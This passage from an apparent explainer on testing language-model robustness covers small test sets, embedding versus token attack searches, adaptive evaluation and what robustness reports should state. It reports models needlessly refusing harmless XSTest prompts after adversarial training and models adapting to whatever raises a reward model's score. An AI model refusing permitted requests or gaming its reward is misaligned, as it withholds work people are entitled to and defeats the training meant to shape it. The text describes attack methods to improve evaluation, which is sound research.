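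Finally, many of these tests are small. Xhonneux and colleagues found that no attack succeeded against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, but they tested only 40 requests, and an attack with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 40 about one time in 20. The number of attempts also matters. When Dékány and colleagues sampled replies more randomly, the average success rate hardly changed, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten attempts rose.

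An embedding attack with unrestricted vectors can help a tester interpret a failed token search, as long as both change the same positions and target the same output.

| Vector search | Token search | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model has a weakness that tokens can trigger |
| Succeeds | Fails | The model can still produce the behaviour, but it is unclear whether any tokens trigger it |
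| Fails | Succeeds | The vector search was too weak, because the embeddings of the successful tokens would have worked |
| Fails | Fails | The model may be unusually robust, or both searches may be too weak |

The second row is probably the most common outcome for a model with adversarial training. That outcome is a reason to keep searching if the attacker can only send text, but it is already a security failure if the attacker has the weights.

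### What a robustness report should state

People can easily overestimate a fixed set of attacks as a test, especially when the developer has trained against some of them. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Training a language model to get high scores from a reward model is a natural example, because the language model keeps adapting to whatever raises its score. Tamber and colleagues found that language models trained this way drifted less from their original behaviour when the reward model had been adversarially trained. A judge model also chose these language models' answers slightly more often, by 46.3% to 42.6% in one comparison.

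A report that claims robustness should state:

- whether the attacker can supply vectors, token IDs or only text
- which encodings and search rules the tester used, and how success changed as the compute budget grew
- how the same searches performed on the undefended model
- which attacks, or close relatives of them, were part of the training
- on what share of requests at least one attack succeeded, with the number of requests, the attempts per request and the judge
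- how the tester adapted the attacks to the defence
- how many harmless requests the model refused, with the chat template switched on.

Scores for needless refusals need as much detail as the attack results. The MixAT and DAT studies both tested Llama-3-8B on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting such refusals. Adversarial training with CAT appeared to lower the model's score by 50 points in one study (from 98% to 48%) and by 20 in the other (from 66% to 46%).
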